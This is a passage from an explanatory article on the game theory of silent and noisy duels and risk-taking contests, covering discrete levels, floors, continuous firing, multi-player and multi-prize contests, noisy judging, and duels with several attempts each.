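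But silence doesn't always help the stronger player. Suppose the weaker player matches the stronger one up to p = 0.4, stays at about 0.4 until the stronger player reaches 0.6, then quickly catches up. In the noisy duel, both fire just as the weaker player is about to catch up, and the stronger player gets 60% of the prize. In the silent duel, the stronger player gets about 52%, by the method used earlier for unequal players. The silent duel's outcome depends on the players' skills over the whole range, not just at a single moment as in the noisy duel.

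In the noisy duel, both players can fail only if they fire at the same instant. The joint-failure rule still matters, because equal players both plan to fire at 1/2. If nobody gets the prize after a joint failure, players who fire together each expect 3/8 of it. Either could expect 1/2 by letting the other fire first, so they no longer want to fire together.

Teraoka also covers duels in which the players can't be sure whether a shot will be silent or noisy. Suppose each player hears the other's miss with probability h. If h is below 1, a fixed plan is no longer completely safe, but the loss can be small. The best fixed level satisfies

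(1 + h)(2p − 1) + (1 − h)p² = 0,

and it guarantees a share of the prize equal to p. With h = 0, this is the 41.4% of the silent duel. It rises to 46.4% when players hear half of the misses and to 49.4% when they hear nine in ten. Players who almost always hear each other therefore gain very little by randomising.

### Having only a few levels

Suppose a player in the classical silent duel always chooses 1/2. If the opponent chooses a higher level q, the player's expected score is (1 − q)/2, which is never negative. If the opponent chooses a lower q, the score is (1 − 3q)/2, which is negative only when q is above 1/3. So 1/2 is safe exactly when no available level lies strictly between 1/3 and 1/2.

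The activity sheet *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels* has a dice version for two players. Each secretly writes down a number from 1 to 6, which is both the second at which they fire and the number of faces on the die that count as a hit. The success probabilities therefore run from 1/6 to 1 in steps of 1/6. The next table, calculated from the sheet's rules, gives the worst expected score for each number.

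| Number chosen | Success probability | Worst score, silent | Worst score, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 5/6 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

In the silent version, 3 is the only number a player can choose every time without losing on average, whatever the opponent chooses. An opponent who undercuts it with 2 has only a 1/3 chance of success and breaks even on average. A player can also choose 6, which always succeeds, up to one time in nine and 3 otherwise, and still not lose on average.

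In the noisy version, 4 is also safe. The activity sheet suggests 4 may be the better choice, because it never does worse than 3 and does better against an opponent who chooses 5 or 6. With a continuous range of levels, waiting until 2/3 would be a mistake, because the opponent could fire at 0.6.

The same calculation works for other levels. If certainty is available, a fixed choice x is safe when x is at least 1/2 and no available level lies strictly between x/(1 + x) and x. For example, certainty is safe if no level strictly between 1/2 and 1 is available.

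On an evenly spaced grid, sixths are the finest steps that allow a safe fixed choice. The gap between x/(1 + x) and x is at least 1/6 for every x from 1/2 upward, so a grid with smaller steps always has a level inside it. Romanuke's theorems for evenly spaced firing moments give the same result. When accuracy rises linearly to 1, there is a safe fixed choice with steps of a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth. Steps of a fifth allow none, although they are coarser than sixths, because that grid doesn't include 1/2.

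A fixed choice doesn't suddenly become useless on a finer grid. The next table shows the best fixed choice and the share of the prize it guarantees.

| Available levels | Best fixed choice | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| Sixths | 1/2 | 50% |
| Fifths | 3/5 | 48% |
| Eighths | 1/2 | 46.9% |
| Tenths | 1/2 | 45% |
| Hundredths | 0.42 | 41.9% |
| All levels | 0.414 | 41.4% |

When choices are limited to fifths, players can secure the last 2% by randomizing among three choices that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. On average, 0.4 beats 0.6 by 0.04, 0.6 beats certainty by 0.2, and certainty beats 0.4 by 0.2. In equilibrium, each player chooses 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 5/11 each and certainty with probability 1/11. Neither player chooses 0.2 or 0.8, because those choices lose on average against this mixture.

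When the levels are unevenly spaced, adding more need not make randomising necessary. Romanuke (2024), in *Pure Strategy Saddle Points in the Generalized Progressive Discrete Silent Duel*, studied firing moments that get closer together towards the end of the duel, at 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with a last moment at 1. If accuracy rises linearly to 1, firing at 1/2 is optimal however many moments there are, because all the extra ones come after 1/2. The same is true of the sequence 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which Romanuke (2024) examined in *Pure strategy solutions in progressive discrete silent duel with linear accuracy*.

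If accuracy improves mostly at the end, the best fixed choice may be to wait until a hit is certain. Romanuke (2026), in *Optimality of Penultimate and Final Time Moments in 1-Bullet Silent Duels*, considers evenly spaced moments and an accuracy function that rises exponentially. The final moment is the only optimal one if the curve is steep enough, which by the paper's formula means that a shot at the second-to-last moment has less than an even chance of hitting. With five moments, the success probabilities in the borderline case are 0, 0.08, 0.23, 0.50 and 1, and the last two moments are equally good.

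Players may also do best to wait if even the last shot is unlikely to hit. In Romanuke's evenly spaced model with eleven moments, both should wait until the end if accuracy never rises above 1/9. Both shots would then hit only about once in 80 duels. A player who fires one moment earlier wins those duels but loses at least as much through lower accuracy.

These results apply most directly when the choices come in steps. *Optimal Time Moments in a Uniform 1-Bullet Silent Duel* (Romanuke, 2026) suggests uses in computer networks, including timing block proposals in blockchains. In other cases, the steps may exist only in the model. A researcher who describes projects as having a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success may still be able to choose one at 47%, and so undercut a rival who always chooses 50%.

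### A floor on the success probability

An organiser could also prevent undercutting by refusing attempts below some success probability b. In Ha's version of the duel, both players find their guns empty and have to reload while they walk, so neither can fire until accuracy reaches b.

A floor b of up to 1/3 changes nothing, because the players in the classical duel never go below 1/3. If b is between 1/3 and 1/2, both players put a point mass on b. They can do this only at the floor, because an opponent would undercut a point mass anywhere else.

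We can find the size of the point mass with two conditions. As in the classical duel, certainty must break even, so each player must succeed half the time overall. This again gives the density 1/(4p³), now starting at some level a above the floor. If α is the point mass on b, an average success probability of 1/2 and a total probability of 1 require

αb + (1/a − 1)/4 = 1/2 and α + (1/a² − 1)/8 = 1.

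The solution is

α = (3b − 1)/(2b²) and a = b/(2 − 3b).

With b = 0.4, this gives the solution mentioned earlier, with a point mass of 0.2/0.32 = 0.625 and a density that starts at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so neither player chooses a level between 0.4 and 0.5.

This gap exists because a player who moves just above the floor of 0.4 loses, instead of tying, when the opponent chooses 0.4 and both succeed. The opponent chooses 0.4 with probability 0.625, and both players then succeed with probability 0.16, so the move lowers the player's expected score by 0.625 × 0.16 = 0.1. Each further percentage point of accuracy adds back 0.01, so the player breaks even only at 0.5.

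| Floor b | Point mass on b | Where the density starts | Each player's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or lower | 0 | 0.333 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.368 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.692 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1 | No density | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1 | No density | 60% |

Once the floor reaches 1/2, both players choose it. For example, with a floor of 0.6, a player at the floor wins 60% of the time against an opponent who waits for certainty, so the opponent has no reason to wait.

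Under the coin-toss rule, an organiser who introduces a floor to prevent failures makes joint failure less common only if the floor is above 1/2. With any floor up to 1/2, both players still fail in 25% of contests, as the last column of the table shows, because the floor rules out the riskiest attempts but also draws players away from the levels just above it.

With a floor, the rule for equal successes also matters in practice. When b = 0.4, both players choose the floor in 39% of contests, and both succeed there in about 6% of all contests. The solution above assumes that such a tie scores 0, which is equivalent to splitting the prize or tossing a coin for it. Giving tied players nothing would make the floor less attractive.

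### Spreading the shot over time

Undercutting also fails if a player can fire a little at a time, as in the duels Shapley studied in 1949. Lang and Kimeldorf solved a silent duel of this kind for equal players in *Duels with Continuous Firing* (1975). They showed that each player has an optimal pure strategy, which is a fixed schedule for using up the ammunition.

A simple version shows how this can work. Suppose each player has one shot's worth of ammunition and can release it in a stream. Releasing a small share x of it at success probability p misses with probability (1 − p)ˣ, so releasing everything at once hits with probability p, as in the ordinary duel. The chance of a hit per unit of ammunition is then

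λ(p) = −ln(1 − p)

for very small amounts. It increases with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1.

A little extra ammunition at level p is useful only if both players are still standing when they reach it. A hit is then worth 1, while carrying on is worth 0 because the players are equal. The value of the extra ammunition is therefore λ(p) times the chance that both are still standing. Since players can move ammunition between levels, this product must be the same at every level where they fire.

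So as λ(p) rises, the chance that both players are still standing must fall in inverse proportion. That chance falls by the same amount for each unit of ammunition the players use, and it must reach 0 when the ammunition runs out. This happens if the players start firing when λ(p) = 1/2, at p ≈ 0.393. From then on, the chance that both are still standing equals the share of ammunition each has left, 1/(2λ(p)).

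| Success probability p | Ammunition left | Chance that both are still standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.393 or lower | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.632 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 11% |

An opponent who knows this schedule can't exploit it. Firing slightly earlier gets ahead of only a tiny part of the player's ammunition, whereas in the ordinary duel it gets ahead of the whole shot. Firing below 0.393 wastes ammunition because the hit rate is low. Because both players keep some ammunition until they are almost certain to hit, the chance that both fail disappears.

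Lang and Kimeldorf point out that their pure strategies also solve the noisy version of the duel. If the opponent follows a fixed schedule, a player already knows when each part of the ammunition will be used, so hearing it gives no new information. But in the ordinary silent duel, the sound of a shot would reveal the opponent's random choice. For unequal players, Lang and Kimeldorf offer only a conjecture.

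This way of avoiding randomness works only if a player can divide the attempt. A company can spread an advertising budget over several months, but a high jumper has to choose one height for each jump. *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (Positselskaya, 2007) describes a class of duels that combines the two cases. In these "fighter-bomber duels", one player fires continuously and the other fires separate shots.

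A large supply of separate bullets can work almost as well as a continuous stream. In *Asymptotic properties of discrete duels*, Kimeldorf and Lang (1977; online 2016) found pure strategies that are nearly optimal when both players have many bullets, whether the guns are silent or noisy.

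## What changes with more players or more prizes?

Players take more risk when more of them compete for one prize, and less when there are more prizes. In the classical duel, each player fails half the time. If ten equally skilled players compete for one prize and share it when everyone fails, each fails 77% of the time. If the same ten compete for nine prizes, and nobody receives the unclaimed ones, each fails 17% of the time.

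### One prize, any number of players

Alpern and Howard prove that a contest between n equally skilled players has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, for any consolation prize c with 0 ≤ c < 1. With c = 1/n, the players share the prize when everyone fails.

Like the two-player proof, the analysis uses the players' scores instead of their attempts and counts a failure as the lowest score. This approach comes from *Winner-Take-All Games*, where each player chooses a distribution of scores and cares only about having the highest score.

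Let φ be each player's failure rate, and let H(p) be the chance that one particular rival does not succeed at a level riskier than p. The proof then has four steps:

1. As in the duel, no level of success can have a point mass, so ties between successes have probability zero.
2. A success at p wins if none of the n − 1 rivals has a riskier success. The rivals act independently, so this has probability H(p)ⁿ⁻¹. A failure earns c if all the rivals fail too. Every level in the range must give the same expected winnings v, so p H(p)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − p)cφⁿ⁻¹ = v.
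3. A player who chooses certainty wins exactly when all the rivals fail, so v = φⁿ⁻¹.
4. The organiser pays 1 if anyone succeeds and nc if everyone fails. The players' winnings must add up to the same amount, so nφⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − φⁿ + ncφⁿ.

The last equation has one solution for φ between 0 and 1. With φ and v known, taking an (n − 1)th root in step 2 gives H(p). The range starts where H(p) = 1, and the density of attempts follows from H(p) as in the two-player game.

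Hilhorst and Appert-Rolland (2017), in *Mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium for a discontinuous symmetric N-player game*, had already solved the shared-prize case with a longer derivation. They worked directly with the density of attempts, so they had to differentiate the indifference condition three times and solve a nonlinear differential equation. Both methods give the same formula.

If the players share the prize when they all fail, the prize is always awarded, so each of the n players expects 1/n of it. Each player then fails with probability n^(−1/(n−1)) and chooses success probabilities between 1/(n + 1) and 1. With three players, for example, the chosen success probability p has density 1/(3√(p⁵(2 + p))) between 1/4 and 1.

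If nobody receives the prize when all n players fail, each player's failure rate φ satisfies φⁿ⁻¹(n + φ) = 1. Each player's expected winnings and the lowest p in the range both equal 1/(n + φ).

| Players | Lowest p, shared | Lowest p, no award | Failure rate, shared | Failure rate, no award | All fail, shared | All fail, no award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 25% | 17% |
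| 3 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.577 | 0.532 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 13% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.95% | 0.95% |

As the number of players grows, each player fails more often, but all of them fail together less often. The organiser also gets harder tasks done. With no award for joint failure, the chance that somebody succeeds at a task with a success probability of 1/2 or less rises from 31% with two players to 57% with three and 85% with ten.

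### Why the joint-failure rule matters less

In the two-player contest, sharing the prize after a joint failure makes the players noticeably bolder. With ten players, sharing hardly changes their boldness, because a player who fails gets a tenth of the prize, and only if all nine rivals fail too.

Under the sharing rule, the chance that all of a player's rivals fail is 1/n in equilibrium, so a failure is worth 1/n × 1/n = 1/n². The player's overall expected winnings are 1/n, so a failure is worth half as much as an average attempt with two players, but only a tenth as much with ten.

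This depends on the players sharing a single prize. If each of ten players received 3/4 of a prize after a joint failure, the organiser would pay out 7.5 prizes. With that payout, Alpern and Howard's equation gives each player a failure rate of 85%, and everyone fails in 19% of contests instead of 7%.

### Earlier solutions

The 1977 solution by Presman and Sonin is still the most general in one respect, because it lets every player have a different accuracy function. In the 2006 version, they prove, under some assumptions about those functions, that exactly one equilibrium exists and show how to construct it. According to a review of the paper, they hoped the same methods would extend other two-player games of timing to more players. Their model has no consolation prize.

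At about the same time, according to Kurisu, Sakaguchi solved the contest with no award for any number of equal players. Nearly thirty years later, Sakaguchi derived the solution again, in terms of firing times, in *Equilibrium in N-Player Competitive Silent Games of Timing*. Sakaguchi mistakenly writes there that less skilled players start firing earlier. By the paper's own formula, they start later because they take longer to reach the same success probability.

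In *Games of Boldness, Where the Player Performing the Hardest Task Wins*, Henig and O'Neill proved the no-award equilibrium unique and also compared six versions of the contest, which differ in what the players know and in what order they choose. When players take turns and see everything that has happened, going later is an advantage. The paper's results suggest that a contest is fairer if players learn how hard the others' tasks are but not whether the others have succeeded.

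All these solutions assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Sakaguchi's paper also includes a game where they don't. The players all predict the same random number between 0 and 1, and whoever comes closest without going over wins. A higher prediction is riskier, like a harder task, but that one number decides whether each player succeeds.

For two players, the solution is to choose p with density 1/p between 0.368 and 1. The players choose more safely than in the independent contest with no award, with a mean p of 0.63 instead of 0.59. Yet both fail in 26% of games instead of 17%, because a number that makes one player fail often makes the other fail too. With three players, the chance of beating both rivals is no longer a simple power, and Sakaguchi did not find an explicit solution.

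### Very large contests for one prize

With many players, almost everyone attempts something very unlikely to succeed. Hilhorst and Appert-Rolland show that if we multiply each player's p by n, the density of the result, u, approaches 1/u² for u above 1 as n grows. So about half of the players choose a p below 2/n, and about a tenth choose one above 10/n. In a contest with 1,000 players, about half choose a p below 0.2%, and about a tenth choose one above 1%.

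The players don't all choose 1/1,000 because one of them could then gain by switching to certainty. Nobody else would succeed in about 37% of contests, so that player would win about 37% of the time instead of about one time in 1,000. In equilibrium, players make safer attempts often enough to remove this opportunity. The average number of successes is close to the natural logarithm of n. With 1,000 players, about 7 succeed on average, and all of them fail together in only about one contest in 1,000.

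### Several prizes

Gross and Bergstrom extend the contest to n scientists and K equal prizes, with K less than n. The prizes could be jobs, for example. The K most valuable successes win, and nobody receives the unclaimed prizes. A scientist who chooses p has expected winnings of

π(p) = p × ζ(p),

where ζ(p) is the chance that fewer than K of the n − 1 rivals succeed with a riskier project. With one prize, this is the chance that no rival does.

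The model needs no assumption about how scientists feel about risk. Each of them either wins a prize or doesn't, so even a cautious scientist does best by maximising the chance of winning.

The range is again a single interval ending at certainty, and Gross and Bergstrom find the distribution numerically. They start by guessing the equilibrium winnings π. Since every choice in the range earns π, ζ(p) must equal π/p. The number of rivals with riskier successes follows a binomial distribution, so they can use ζ(p) to calculate the chance that a given rival succeeds with a riskier project. This gives the density as before. If the total probability isn't 1, they adjust π and try again.

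The accounting step in Alpern and Howard's proof offers a shortcut. Let m be each scientist's overall chance of success. A scientist who chooses certainty wins if fewer than K rivals succeed, and n times this probability must equal the expected number of prizes awarded. With four scientists and three prizes, for example, this gives

4(1 − m³) = 4m − m⁴,

so m is about 0.708 and each scientist wins with probability 1 − m³, or about 0.645. One side of the equation falls as m rises and the other side increases, so there is only one solution, and therefore only one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

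The next table uses this method for four scientists, the case that Gross and Bergstrom plot first.

| Prizes | Prizes per scientist | Lowest p | Median p | Choices below prizes per scientist | Expected prizes awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.217 | 0.333 | 20% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.428 | 0.491 | 53% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.668 | 78% | 2.58 |

Fewer prizes lead to riskier choices, but even slight competition has a surprisingly large effect. With nine prizes for ten scientists, choices of p start at 0.814, half are within 0.001 of that level, and 94% are below 0.9, the minimum we might expect. If everyone else succeeded 90% of the time, a scientist who chose certainty would win nothing in the 39% of contests where all nine rivals succeeded, but one who took slightly more risk than the rivals would be sure to win a prize with any success.

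Gross and Bergstrom apply this to research teams whose members are in different contests. They compare an assistant professor competing against nine others for nine promotions to a postdoc competing against nine others for three jobs. The postdoc's range starts at 0.273, and the median choice is about 0.31. Only about 3% of the postdoc's choices are as safe as the riskiest project the professor would consider. If they have to work on the same project, they will probably disagree about how risky it should be.

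As a contest grows and the share of winners stays the same, the scientists' choices become more alike. When half of them can win, the share who choose a p above 0.6 falls from 37% with two scientists to about 13% with 20 and 4% with 200. In the limit, everyone chooses a p equal to the share of winners, K/n. The number of successes then equals the number of prizes, so every success wins. A riskier project would only succeed less often, and a safer one would rank too low to win.

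Gross and Bergstrom infer from their plots that large finite contests approach this limit. The payoff equation can prove it:

- A scientist's expected winnings equal the lowest p in the range, because a success there always wins. They also equal the chance that fewer than K rivals succeed, which is what certainty earns.
- In a very large contest, that chance is close to 1 if the average p is clearly below K/n, and close to 0 if it is clearly above.
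- Neither is possible. The scientists can't win more than K/n prizes each on average, and if the average p is above K/n, they claim almost all the prizes and win about K/n each.
- So the average p must approach K/n. The expected winnings, and with them the lowest p, must approach K/n too. Almost all choices must then be close to K/n.

This is consistent with the result for one prize, where the choices stay spread out relative to 1/n. The share of scientists who succeed is almost predictable when there are many prizes, but with only one, the outcome still depends on a few successes, however many people compete.

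Stronger competition also leads to more risk in other models. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a model by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler in which contestants take more risk when a smaller share of them can win. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, reach the same conclusion for contests over grades, promotions and jobs. They add that this risk weakens the link between ability and selection, so an organiser who wants to pick the best people may do better with less competition.

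Gross and Bergstrom think competition in science counteracts the pressures that make researchers cautious. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2023), they asked why the rewards for discovery don't lead researchers to take on enough risky projects. According to Musser's summary in *Risky Business* (2026), their answer was that other scientists judge researchers by their output, so researchers play safe to have something to show. But Bergstrom told Musser about a student who was willing to gamble because the academic job market made losing almost certain. That fits the contest model, although one student's remark is hardly a test of it.

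The contest paper dates from September 2025 and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or drawn a published reply. The *Publications* list on the biologist Bergstrom's website includes the earlier paper on risk aversion but not this one.

### When players can opt out

A young researcher who wants an academic job has to compete for one, but an established researcher doesn't have to aim for a famous journal. In Gross and Bergstrom's opt-in model, any successful study can appear in a specialist journal, which is worth 1. The best K successes appear in an elite journal instead, which is worth 1 + β. A study that the elite journal rejects still earns the full 1, and a failed study earns nothing. The payoff becomes

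π(p) = p(1 + βζ(p)).

The solution is simplest when the number of researchers is very large. Suppose the elite journal has room for a share r of them. A safe project earns 1 for certain. A riskier project that succeeds with probability p, and is sure of a place in the elite journal if it does, earns p(1 + β) on average. The two projects earn the same on average when p = 1/(1 + β).

If r(1 + β) is less than 1, a share r(1 + β) of the researchers choose this p and the rest choose certainty. Those who compete then produce exactly enough successes to fill the elite journal. If r(1 + β) is 1 or more, everyone competes and chooses p = r, as in the contest without an exit.

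The next table applies these results to an elite journal with room for a quarter of the researchers.

| Premium β | Researchers who compete | Their p | Share of all studies that succeed | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.25 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.25 | 25% | 1.25 |

Raising the premium from 1 to 3 leaves the researchers no better off on average. It draws more of them into the competition, they take more risk, and the extra failures cancel out the gain. The share of studies that succeed falls from 75% to 25%.

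Adding places in the elite journal doesn't make those who compete more cautious either, as long as some researchers still play safe. With β = 1, if the journal has places for 20% of researchers instead of 10%, the share who compete rises from 20% to 40%, and all of them still choose p = 0.5.

Gross and Bergstrom calculate the finite version numerically for 20 researchers and five places. When the premium is small, they find the same division between researchers who try for the elite journal and those who choose projects almost certain to succeed, although the choices are more spread out.

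Attitudes to risk matter more here than in the compulsory contest, because there are three possible rewards instead of two. A cautious researcher may prefer a certain reward of 1 to an even chance of 2 or nothing, although the two are equally good in the model.

### When judges make mistakes

So far, the judges can always tell which of two successes is more valuable. Gross and Bergstrom argue that if they can't, researchers have less reason to take risks. If the judges can tell success from failure but rank the successes at random, a harder project fails more often and gains nothing in return, so everyone should choose a project that is certain to succeed. For moderate amounts of noise in the judging, Gross and Bergstrom expect a smooth transition between these two extremes, but they give no calculation or proof.

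A simple two-player version supports them. Suppose that nobody gets the prize after a joint failure and that, when both players succeed, the judges pick the harder success with probability w. The indifference condition and the organiser's accounts then give

m² − 2(1 + w)m + 2 = 0,

where m is again each player's overall chance of success.

| Chance that judges pick the harder success | Lowest p | Each player's success rate |
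|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.414 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 72% |
| 60% | 0.742 | 85% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% |

Judges who are wrong a quarter of the time therefore make the players much more cautious. But this version assumes that judges err as often when results are very different as when they are similar. Real judges are more likely to confuse nearly equal results. Players would then gain less from attempting something slightly harder than a rival, though a much harder success would still usually win.

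The effect may therefore depend on the kind of noise as well as the amount. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) found this for a related question, how hard people work when the ranking is noisy. Higher variance does not always reduce effort, so "more noise" needs a more careful definition before we can say what it does. Nobody seems to have worked out the corresponding conditions for risk-taking in the silent duel.

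## What if each player can try several times?

A player with several silent attempts makes one at a random moment in each of a series of time windows. For example, if two equally skilled players have two attempts each, both make their first when the success probability p is between 1/5 and 1/3, and their second when p is between 1/3 and 1.

Restrepo's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Decisions with Applications to Tactical Problems* (1955), which Karlin supervised, described some optimal strategies for silent duels. The general construction, for any number of attempts, followed in 1957 but later became hard to find. The textbooks Kun checked either stated only that optimal strategies exist or covered just one or two bullets, so Kun bought a second-hand copy of the 1957 volume.

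The first success still wins, and the score is 0 if both players fail every attempt. As with one attempt, each player can fix a whole plan in advance. Teraoka (2012), in *決闘のゲーム理論* ("The game theory of duels"), explains that this makes the silent game much easier to solve than the noisy one, where players must revise their plans as they hear each other's attempts.

### Two attempts each

If both players' success probability equals the time, Restrepo's solution for two attempts is:

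- first attempt: density 1/(8p³) between 1/5 and 1/3
- second attempt: density 1/(4p³) between 1/3 and 1

The two draws are independent. The first density integrates to 1, since (25 − 9)/16 = 1.

The second attempt follows the classical one-attempt solution exactly. When p reaches 1/3, both players have one attempt left. If neither has succeeded, they therefore face the classical duel, whose solution never uses levels below 1/3.

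On average, the first attempt succeeds a quarter of the time and the second succeeds half the time. A player therefore fails at both with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

To check the solution, we can calculate what a success at level p is worth to the opponent, compared with never succeeding. It is 3/8 + 1/(4p) in the first window and 3/(8p) in the second. A last attempt anywhere in the second window therefore adds p × 3/(8p) = 3/8 to the opponent's expected score. An attempt in the first window, followed by one in the second, adds

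p(3/8 + 1/(4p)) + (1 − p) × 3/8 = 5/8.

An opponent who never succeeds has an expected score of −5/8, so these replies all break even. Other replies break even or lose.

| Opponent's two attempts | Opponent's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | −0.125 |
| Both at 0.2 | −0.040 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | −0.063 |
| Both at 1 | −0.250 |

Kun quotes Restrepo's formula for equally skilled players with any number of attempts. From last to first, the windows start at 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, with densities 1/(4p³), 1/(8p³), 1/(12p³) and so on. With one attempt each, only the window starting at 1/3 remains, which gives the classical solution.

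| Attempts each | Lowest p | Chance that a player never succeeds | Chance that neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.200 | 38% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 31% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.077 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 18% | 3% |

The early windows are narrow. With ten attempts each, the first runs from 1/21 to 1/19. The last window is always wide, but it matters less when the players have more attempts, because one of them is more likely to have succeeded before it opens at 1/3. The duel is still undecided at that point in 56% of cases with two attempts each, compared with 12% with ten. This helps explain why Kimeldorf and Lang could find fixed plans that are nearly optimal when both players have many bullets.

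With several attempts, the duel and the contest are no longer always the same game. Duelists must make their riskiest attempt first, but a weightlifter can start with an easier one and choose the next after seeing the result. Against an opponent who uses the two-attempt solution, a competitor could start with a lift that has a 1/3 chance of success. After a success, they would try one with a 1/5 chance, and after a failure, one that is certain to succeed. This plan has an expected score of 1/30 instead of 0. The duel's solution therefore applies to the contest only if competitors fix all their levels beforehand or have to work from hard to easy.

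### What sets the density

For unequal players, let P(t) and Q(t) again be their success probabilities at time t. The first player's windows start at times a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, and the second player's start at b₁ to bₘ. Each window ends where the player's next one begins, and the last ends at 1. Restrepo's density for the first player's attempt in window i is hᵢf\*(t), where

f\*(t) = [product of 1 − Q(bⱼ) over every bⱼ later than t] × Q′(t)/(Q(t)²P(t)).

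The last part is the one-attempt density. As before, it makes the first player's attempts frequent enough to stop the second from waiting.

The product in brackets accounts for the second player's later attempts. A player who can try again loses less by failing, and so has less to gain from waiting for better odds. The first player therefore needs fewer attempts to deter the second from waiting.

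We can find the exact size of this effect by comparing two neighbouring windows. Let r(t) be what a success at time t is worth to the second player, compared with never succeeding. In the last window, Q(t)r(t) must equal some constant c. In the window before it, a failure still leaves an attempt worth c, so a success gains only r(t) − c, and the player is indifferent if Q(t)(r(t) − c) is constant. At the boundary b between the windows, r(b) = c/Q(b), so this second constant is c(1 − Q(b)). The first player's density is proportional to these constants, so its value just before b is 1 − Q(b) times its value just after.

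The number hᵢ adjusts for the first player's own earlier attempts. A shot in a later window can beat the opponent only if the earlier shots have missed, so it deters less and has to be denser. If Dᵢ is the average chance of success in window i, then

hᵢ = (1 − Dᵢ)hᵢ₊₁.

In the two-attempt example, h₂ = 1/4 and D₁ = 1/4, so h₁ = 3/16. Multiplying h₁ by 1 − 1/3 for the opponent's last attempt gives 1/8, the coefficient in the first window.

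### Finding the windows from the end backwards

The calculation starts with the last window because the earlier densities depend on it. If the first player has no point mass, the start of the last window satisfies

∫ₐ¹ (1 − P(t)) f\*(t) dt = 2.

When P(t) = Q(t) = t, this becomes 3a² + 2a − 1 = 0, so a = 1/3. The density must integrate to 1, which gives h₂ = 1/4.

For each earlier window, the density must also integrate to 1, and hᵢ must fit the value already found for the next window. Together these conditions give

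∫ (1 − P(t)) f\*(t) dt = 1/hᵢ₊₁,

with the integral running over window i. In the example, the right side is 4 and the equation reduces to 15a² + 2a − 1 = 0, so a = 1/5.

When the players differ, Kun (2022) follows Restrepo's procedure for calculating both sets of windows together:

1. Calculate where each player's last window would start, and keep the later of the two times.
2. Recalculate the other player's window, because the time just kept changes that player's density.
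3. Continue backwards until every attempt has a window.
4. If one player's first window starts earlier than the other's, give that player a point mass at time 1 on the last attempt. Repeat the calculation with different point masses until both players start together.

Kun adds a correction for the case where the two times in step 1 are equal. The procedure must then keep both, or it gives the wrong answer even for identical players.

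Kun's program reproduces the solution for three attempts each and the earlier one-attempt example with success probabilities p and p². But with two attempts each and the same difference in skill, one of its densities integrates to 1.24 instead of 1. The weaker player's last window starts partway through the stronger player's, and the density should jump at that point. But when the program calculates the windows, it applies the factor 1 − Q(b) on both sides of that point.

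Applying the factor only before the boundary gives a valid solution:

| | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, on the stronger player's scale | 0.336 to 0.478 | 0.336 to 0.492 |
| Second attempt, on the same scale | 0.478 to 1 | 0.492 to 1 |
| Point mass at certainty | 0 | 0.104 |

The stronger player's share of the prize rises from 62% with one attempt each to 68% with two.

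### Two attempts against one

Now suppose the players are equally skilled, but one has two attempts and the other has one. If neither had a point mass, the equations would start the first player's windows at 1/5 and the second player's at 1/3. Attempts well before the opponent's earliest one would be needlessly risky, so the player with two attempts moves some probability to the end. Restrepo's conditions then give this solution:

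- The player with two attempts makes the first between 0.285 and 0.464, and the second between 0.464 and 1. The second attempt waits for certainty with probability 0.268.
- The player with one attempt makes it anywhere from 0.285 to 1. The density is 0.138/p³ below 0.464 and 0.258/p³ above it.

The density of the single attempt almost doubles at 0.464, where the opponent moves on to a last attempt and has more reason to wait.

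The player with two attempts has an expected score of about 0.306, or 65% of the prize. A second attempt is therefore a slightly bigger advantage than succeeding with probability p when the opponent succeeds with probability p². Here the player with the advantage has the point mass, whereas in the earlier skill example the weaker player had it. The player with two attempts can save one for the end because they can use the other earlier.

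Hearing the shots would help the player with two attempts a little. Teraoka gives the recursive formulas that Fox and Kimeldorf found in 1969 for noisy duels with any number of bullets. With two bullets against one, both players plan to fire at p = 1/3, and the player with two bullets has an expected score of 1/3, equivalent to 67% of the prize. Duels with several bullets are harder when only one player has a silencer, and Teraoka described the general problem as open in 2012.

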